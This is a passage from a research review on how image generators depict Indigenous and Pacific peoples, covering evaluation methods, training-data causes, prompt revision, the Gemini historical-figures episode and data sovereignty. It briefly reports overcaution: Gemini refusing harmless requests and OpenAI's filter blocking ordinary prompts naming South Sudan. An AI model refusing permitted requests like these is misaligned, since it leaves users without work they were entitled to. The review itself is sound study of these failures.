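| What it tends to miss | Whether the pictures are right | Features the coders don't know to look for | Faults outside the panel's knowledge |
| Main costs | Computing | Researchers' time | Recruitment, pay and distress |
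| If someone repeats it | Same pictures, same score | A second coder may differ | A new panel may differ for good reasons |

Paying people to judge pictures costs much more than using CLIP, which can compare thousands for very little money. *Going PLACES* paid participants an average of $120 to $150 each. For the 524 identified students, that comes to between $63,000 and $79,000, or roughly $2.40 to $3 per reported picture, excluding supervisors and the researchers' time. The work also put a strain on students. At the Punjab university, about 39% of them used the counsellor the project provided. University of Leeds' *AIAI* values that project at £56,000, which includes work on the custom generator.

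A study can't be repeated exactly if the image generator changes. *Back to the Communities* reports that similar prompts entered within a short time produced suspiciously similar pictures, even for different users, possibly because Gemini reused parts of earlier results. Such reuse would raise CLIP similarity and make the model look more stereotyped than it is. Some downloaded pictures also showed different clothes and faces from the versions on screen. Saving the exact files that people judged would at least let others check the judgements.

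Rauh and colleagues report that AIAI participants often used small and sometimes broken phones, while other people saw the pictures on large monitors. A wrong weaving pattern that is obvious on a monitor may be invisible on a phone.

None of the three projects had outsiders rate the same pictures as members of the culture, so nobody has measured how much more members notice. The lederhosen example comes closest to such a test, but it had only three raters. A proper test would show the same pictures to Kaingang people, other Brazilians and foreign researchers, and compare the errors each group found.

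Researchers could also use the methods in sequence. Kaingang participants might name the features that matter, coders could count those features in a large set of pictures and a comparison set, and the participants could then check a sample of the coding. Tulián's remark about children would suit this approach, because testing it requires only two sets of pictures and a count of smiles.

### Who may speak for a people

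The AIAI participants joined largely through the contacts of Sebastián Gerlic, who directs the Brazilian organisation Thydêwá, and the Bolivian artist Sandra De Berduccy. Their peoples did not appoint them. Potiguara notes that the participants have different responsibilities and authority in their communities. In January 2024, some of them met in Maringá, Brazil, for a follow-on project, described in the University of Leeds' *INDIGENIA*, and drafted a manifesto on digital life. One of its demands is that Indigenous peoples help regulate digital technology through representatives they choose themselves.

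Anyone with enough knowledge of a culture can recognise errors in how it is depicted. A Kaingang artist can point out that the faces in a picture are not Kaingang, just as the man from Myanmar could reject the supposed Rohingya pictures. Approving a picture on behalf of a people requires a mandate from them, particularly if it shows a restricted design or a ceremony, so three raters who like a picture cannot give permission for everyone else. Workshop participants in *Back to the Communities* worried that companies would take cultural knowledge from communities in the name of consultation, and one suggested that a model should refuse to depict a people who do not want to be in its training data.

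## Causes of the errors and attempts to correct them

Most of the studies blame training data for the huts, headdresses and missing people, but hardly any of them examined training data. The researchers mostly looked at the output and worked backwards to a likely cause:

| Case | Proposed cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No resemblance to Papua New Guineans in "a person from Oceania" | Little data on marginalised groups, most of it stereotyped | Inferred from the pictures |
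| Feathered headgear in place of caps | An old Western view of Indigenous people | Inferred from the pictures |
| A painted hut as an Aboriginal Australian's house | Few pictures tagged "Aboriginal", many of them caricatures | Inferred from the pictures |
| A Papuan headdress on a First Nations man | Captions that omit the language group | Inferred from one picture |
| Sora's sepia portrait of a Māori man | Colonial pictures in online archives | Resemblance to old studio portraits |
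| Midjourney's "exotic African family" for Kanak people | Colonial language copied for a century | Shared vocabulary |
| Kangaroos and the outback in everyday Australian scenes | Prompt revision | The same image models, run with original and revised prompts |
| Traditional dress on people from 206 countries | Training data and prompt revision | The revised prompts themselves |

Outsiders cannot check the data behind Sora, DALL-E 3 or Midjourney because the companies have not published it. LAION, whose collection Stability AI used for early versions of Stable Diffusion, published its captions and the web addresses of its pictures. In 2022 the programmers Andy Baio and Simon Willison made 12 million of these entries searchable and found that about a million pictures came from Pinterest. LAION withdrew the full collection in December 2023, after researchers found links to child abuse images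 in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024.

None of the studies of Indigenous or Pacific peoples seems to have searched the captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. Someone could collect the captions that mention Papua New Guinea and ask Papua New Guineans how many of the pictures show festivals, to test whether the training data explains that model's errors. This would not explain the feathered headgear in Stable Diffusion XL's images, because Stability AI trained that model on an internal collection that it has not published.

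### Too few pictures, or too many of one kind

A shortage of pictures and a surplus of old ones should cause different errors. A model trained on few pictures of a people will probably fill the gaps with features of similar groups, which would explain the Papuan headdress. A model trained on many pictures of one kind should keep producing that kind, as in Sora's near-identical portraits. Adding pictures would help with the first problem, but it would help with the second only if the new pictures differed from the old ones.

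There is little evidence that scarcity of data contributes to these errors. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) compares the level of stereotyping in generated pictures of Indians, Mexicans and Iranians with the number of internet users in India (881 million), Mexico (97 million) and Iran (78 million). The average stereotype score was lower for countries with more users. But chance alone would put three countries in that order one time in six, and India differs from Iran in many other ways, including how much of its web content is in English.

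The number of internet users in a country is also a poor guide to the number of pictures of it online. Few people in Papua New Guinea are online, but tourists take many photographs of its festivals, so there could be plenty of pictures of the country on the web, most of them showing face paint.

The nationality study by Alsudais also suggests that scarcity is not the whole explanation. An earlier version, using only DALL-E 3, found that players wore impractical clothes in 52% of the soccer pictures for the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 17% worldwide. That region includes Gulf states where almost everyone is online. The study did find more traditional dress in pictures of people from poorer countries, but it has no separate result for the Pacific.

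### Captions and text encoders

McMullan and Stasiuk's explanation that captions omit the language group's name is plausible but untested. A researcher could start by comparing a model's pictures of "a Yolŋu man" with its pictures of "an Aboriginal man". If the two sets look the same, the model has not learned the difference, either because the name was missing from the captions or because the text encoder cannot interpret it.

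Researchers can test the encoder without generating any pictures. CLIP is public, so a researcher could enter "Yolŋu", "Noongar" and an invented word, then compare the list of numbers it produces for each with the list for "Aboriginal Australian". If the two real names were no closer to "Aboriginal Australian" than the invented word was, the encoder would be at least part of the problem. If they were much closer, the captions or pictures would be more likely causes. The test would take little work, but none of the studies of Indigenous peoples reports trying it.

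### Filters before and after training

The slight bias toward traditional dress that Alsudais found in CLIP matters for training as well as evaluation, because LAION's compilers used CLIP to decide which image-text pairs to keep. They discarded about 90% of the candidates.

Even a small preference can have a noticeable effect when a filter is that strict. Suppose that traditional dress raises a picture's score by a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the gap Alsudais measured, and that the scores follow a bell curve. A cut-off that keeps 10% of the pictures in modern dress would then keep about 15% of those in traditional dress. If 30% of the photographs of a people showed traditional dress before filtering, the share afterwards would be:

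(0.30 × 0.15) ÷ (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 39%

This is only an illustration, because Alsudais scored generated pictures against short prompts, and web photographs with their original captions might score differently. Many of the pairs that LAION discarded had captions unrelated to the picture, so LAION would have discarded them regardless of the clothing shown.

Aesthetic filtering could have a similar effect if the scoring program scores a photo of a dancer in festival dress higher than a blurry snapshot of a family at dinner. Nobody seems to have tested this for Indigenous or Pacific peoples, although Stability AI's scoring program is public too.

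The evidence about safety filters is more direct. OpenAI's system flagged every prompt that included "South Sudan", and Alsudais could not get pictures for Sudan or Myanmar either, so the study covers 206 countries instead of 209. The filter blocked these three nationalities even in requests as harmless as a picture of a couple cooking dinner. Alsudais also suspected that, for some countries with recent wars, filtering led the system to substitute a general regional look.

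### What prompt revision can explain

Alsudais's study comes closest to a broad test of causes because it covers two generators, three scoring models and the revised prompts from DALL-E 3. The word "traditional" in those prompts is linked to traditional dress in the pictures, which suggests that prompt revision is a cause. However, about two-thirds of the revised prompts with that word were for the cooking scene, and cooking pictures may contain more traditional dress for other reasons, such as the home setting.

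The earlier version of the study allows a better comparison, with one picture from each of 208 countries for each activity:

| | Cooking at home | Playing soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Revised prompts containing "traditional" | 184 (88%) | 9 (4%) |
| Pictures showing traditional dress | 110 (53%) | 57 (27%) |

At least 48 of the soccer pictures showed traditional dress although their revised prompts did not contain the word, and at least 74 of the cooking pictures showed none although their prompts did. The word is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for traditional dress to appear, though it may make it more likely.

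Revision can also add costumes through different wording. One revised soccer prompt asked for people "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting picture showed traditional, impractical clothes. Counting a single word therefore understates the effect of revision.

Urman and colleagues traced some stereotypes to prompt revision and others to the image models. Their experiment is stronger evidence of cause because they changed only the prompt. It would be easy to repeat it with "a Samoan family at home" or "a Māori accountant". Until someone does, it is unclear how much prompt revision contributes to images that show Pacific Islanders in costume.

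### Gemini's diverse senators

Developers also use hidden instructions to correct bias. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI began adding words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to users' prompts in July 2022, without showing users the change. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation diversity failures in AI image generation* describes how a system might expand "a group of pedestrians" into a description that begins "a diverse group of pedestrians". This would reduce erasure by making the default output more varied.

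In February 2024 a correction of this kind went wrong at Google. Its Gemini chatbot had begun generating pictures of people about three weeks earlier. Users found that Gemini showed white historical figures, including the American Founding Fathers, as Black, Native American or Asian, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google apologizes for AI bot generating inaccurate images of ‘diverse’ historical figures*. It also generated racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google paused all image generation of people on 22 February and began to restore it that August with a newer model.

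Raghavan (2024) gives Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Its developers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players may not want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for prompts where a range would be wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

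It is unclear what this "tuning" involved. The press report suggested that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary" into prompts, partly because someone on X claimed to have got the chatbot to describe the process. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cautions that outsiders do not know for certain whether Gemini rewrote prompts. Google could instead have trained the image model to vary people's appearance.

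One of the best-known results came from the prompt "a US senator from the 1800s". DailyAI's *Google pulls Gemini’s image generator feature after controversial results* (2024) reports that the prompt produced Black and Native American women. The Verge, which ran the test, described one set of results as what appeared to be three women of color and an Asian American man, in a report reproduced on downes.ca. The pictures of women were wrong because no woman sat in the Senate until 1922.

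Gemini's picture of a Native American woman in the nineteenth-century Senate hides the exclusion of Native American women from it, even though the picture might look inclusive. Many Native Americans did not become US citizens until 1924, and in the 1800s the Senate approved treaties and laws that took their land. Pupils who saw only this picture could conclude that Native American women had helped to approve them.

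The Verge pointed out that a request for "an American woman" differs from a historical prompt because it describes a diverse group that exists today. Always producing white women in response to that request would be a fault. Google addressed that fault but applied the same correction to prompts whose historical setting already limited who could appear.

A better correction would first check whether the prompt or its setting determines the person's identity. If neither did, the system could choose an identity at random for each picture, in proportion to the population. A set of four pictures of New Zealanders would then include at least one Māori person about 54% of the time (1 − 0.822⁴), and a set of four pictures of Australians would include at least one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person about 14% of the time. Indigenous people would still be missing from many sets, but would appear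 regularly over hundreds of requests.

Choosing proportions that represent people fairly is a political decision as well as a technical one, as Hellmann argues. A picture of New Zealand's parliament, for example, could reflect its current members, the whole population or the partnership that many Māori see in the Treaty of Waitangi, and an algorithm cannot determine which is right.

Adding an identity to a prompt can also cause a new error by replacing erasure with stereotyping. If a hidden instruction added "Indigenous" to "Americans at work", some Indigenous people would appear, but probably in rural settings with sticks, as in the study by Ghosh and colleagues.

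### Rewriting the prompt to remove stereotypes

Prompt revision can also add details that counter a stereotype. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI's Core. They wrote 100 prompts, 34 of which named a nationality, as in "a photo of a Bangladeshi person", and generated four images per prompt with each model.

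They scored the pictures with a Social Stereotype Index:

index = questions answered "yes" ÷ questions asked

For nationalities, GPT-4o, which can interpret pictures, answered 12 questions. Each asked whether the pictures reinforced a negative stereotype about a topic such as clothing, food, skin tone or lifestyle. GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, and the researchers made and scored new pictures. For example, it rewrote "A Bangladeshi person" to describe a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city.

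The average index for nationalities fell 61%, from 0.36 to 0.14. This means GPT-4o found stereotypes in about 4.3 of the 12 categories before the rewrite and 1.7 afterwards. The index fell by about half for DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and by 72% for Stability AI's model.

The fall is large, but GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the results, so it may have been especially good at producing pictures that it would score well. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with about 88% of them, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But they were checking for stereotypes, and nobody from the 34 nationalities assessed whether the new pictures were accurate.

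The researchers noticed that the rewritten prompts produced more generic pictures. Offices, social events and city streets replaced markets and rural scenes, and a group often replaced a single person. If the pictures show people of every nationality in suits outside glass buildings, the index falls, but the pictures become less culturally distinct.

This could be a serious problem for Māori, many of whom wear *moko*, tattoos whose designs represent family and descent. Nanaia Mahuta, New Zealand's foreign minister from 2020 to 2023, has a *moko kauae* on her chin. A program that treated every facial tattoo as a stereotype would remove one from a portrait of a Māori minister, even though it could be accurate. It might also leave a nonsensical design in place, because the index does not measure whether a design is correct.

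Barve and colleagues then interviewed 17 people in the United States, who each compared the original and rewritten pictures for nine prompts. They preferred the rewritten set in 72 of the 153 comparisons and the original in 66, and had no clear preference in 15. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Several participants wanted more diversity but found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined.

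People may picture other groups inaccurately. One participant expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair, but was unsure what Bangladeshis looked like and was thinking of Indian friends. Many Americans probably know even less about Tongans or Niueans. If developers train models to match users' preferences, they may reinforce the errors they are trying to remove. Bangladeshis might have preferred different pictures, but the interviews cannot show this. None of the participants identified as Indigenous or Pacific Islander.

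Rewriting also works only if the image model follows the new prompt, which Stable Diffusion XL failed to do with caps. Barve and colleagues saw a similar limit with occupations. For "a musician," the original and rewritten prompts both produced a Black man with a guitar, first in a studio and then at a concert. Prompt revision needs no retraining, but it changes clothes and settings more easily than it changes whom the model associates with a word.

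### Collecting more Indigenous data

Ghosh and colleagues deliberately do not recommend collecting more pictures of Indigenous peoples when a model has too few good ones. They call such advice "extractivist", meaning that it treats people as a source of material for someone else's product, and compare better data to a "band aid solution". They also point out that governments and researchers have a long history of using data against the people it describes.

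People may agree to one use of a picture and object to another, as many Havasupai did with their blood samples. The Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave samples to researchers at Arizona State University from 1990, expecting a study of diabetes. The researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the people's ancient migrations. Many Havasupai said they had not agreed to these other studies. In 2010, the university settled their claims for $700,000 and returned the remaining samples.

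Ghosh and colleagues also recommend image generators made for particular cultures, with training data and annotators from those cultures. Someone would have to collect that data, so their objection seems to be about who collects data, who controls it and who benefits, not about all data collection. Their example is Kalaido.ai, an Indian generator that accepts prompts in 17 Indian languages. They show its pictures of Indians doing everyday activities and present them as better than Stable Diffusion's pictures of the same activities, but give no scores.

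Indigenous data sovereignty addresses these questions. The best-known statement of its requirements is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. First Nations in Canada have used a similar set since the late 1990s, called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which also covers who physically holds the data.

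Suppose a company wants to train an image generator on a museum's photographic portraits of Māori from the 1860s. Copyright in the photographs has expired, so the company probably does not need anyone's permission. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, however, it would have to ask the sitters' *iwi* (tribes) and families. They might allow use in a history tool for schools but refuse use in advertising. They might also supply the sitters' names and tribes, which would correct the captions.

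Companies would have to ask families for consent before training a model on their portraits. A company can delete a portrait from its collection later, but the model keeps what it learned from the portrait unless the company retrains it or finds a reliable way to remove the effect. If the company has released the model for download, other people will still have copies. An agreement that lets a family withdraw its consent later would therefore need to specify what happens to the trained model.

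Data sovereignty, a people's right to control data about itself, includes the right to keep that data out of training sets. If a people withholds pictures of its ceremonies, a model may depict those ceremonies badly or invent them, unless it also declines requests to depict them. Data sovereignty can therefore conflict with the goal of accurate pictures, and it gives priority to the people's decision.

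Te Hiku Media's speech recognition for the Māori language shows that peoples who control their data can also use it to build AI. In 2018 Te Hiku Media asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and it collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It keeps the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), which requires that they benefit Māori. An image generator is harder to build because it needs pictures of many kinds of scenes, and some would show restricted designs or people who have died.

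Hellmann similarly argues that adding archives curated by Māori, or pictures of resistance to colonisation in New Zealand, could widen what a model produces, but only under Māori control. This could address the lack of gardens and *pā* in Sora's landscapes, but a thousand new pictures would make little difference to a training set with a hundred thousand colonial portraits unless the developers gave the new pictures more weight.

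Full retraining is also expensive, and the Australian Academy of the Humanities says it is often impractical for companies that have already built their models. A smaller option is to train an existing model further on a few dozen or a few hundred pictures, as the AIAI project plans to do. This could teach the model a particular textile pattern, but it would keep its old associations for everything else in the scene.

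### Asking the user

A system could avoid some errors by checking with the user before it makes a picture. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a tool could warn users that generators often put Mexicans in sombreros and ask whether they want one. It could also refuse to turn a vague prompt into a single default picture, or offer several different pictures to choose from.

Asking about a sombrero is awkward because it can bring up a stereotype the user didn't have in mind. For a prompt about an Indigenous person, "Which people do you mean?" would be a better question. It would let an Australian user specify Noongar or Yolŋu and remind other users that these are different peoples. But it would help only if the model could depict the people the user named. Otherwise the user might get the same generic picture and have more reason to trust it.

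Alsudais suggests adapting pictures to the user's location, as chatbots already do with some text answers. Someone in Fiji who asked for "a couple cooking at home" would see a Fijian kitchen. This could make the default less Western, but it would work less well for Indigenous people in countries where they are a minority. A Māori user in Auckland might still get a white couple, and a Samoan user in Los Angeles would presumably get a non-Samoan couple in an American kitchen.

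Hellmann warns that filters meant to block bad pictures can also hide uncomfortable truths, such as colonial violence. A filter that rejected every picture of soldiers attacking Māori would block racist fantasies, but also accurate pictures of the invasion of the Waikato. The filter would therefore make Sora's peaceful version of New Zealand's history harder to correct.

Hellmann considers perhaps the most promising remedy to be AI literacy, which means teaching people how generators work, what data they use and how to prompt them. This could help teachers, who might compare Sora's valley with a drawing from Cook's voyage. It is less useful to someone who sees a generated picture on a website without knowing the prompt or that a program made it. It also leaves users to correct the product, and Ghosh and colleagues note that this burden falls most heavily on the people the product depicts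 badly.

### What developers have published

After the Gemini episode, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). Developers have since published very little about how they correct pictures of Indigenous or Pacific peoples in particular. The most relevant work is *Going PLACES*, the collection of harmful pictures that Google DeepMind researchers helped gather, but it does not report whether Google changed a model in response.

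Outside tests suggest uneven progress. For the same 114 countries, the share of DALL-E 3's cooking pictures that showed traditional dress fell from 57% in June 2024 to 51% in February 2025, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. The change that Urman and colleagues found in revised prompts for Australia may be a deliberate correction, but the companies have not explained it.

A developer could test its own corrections much more easily than outsiders can, because it can switch off each stage of the system. It could run the cap, house and Oceania prompts with and without prompt revision and safety filters, then ask members of the peoples concerned to judge the results. It could also search its training captions for those peoples' names. No company appears to have published such a test for any Indigenous or Pacific people.
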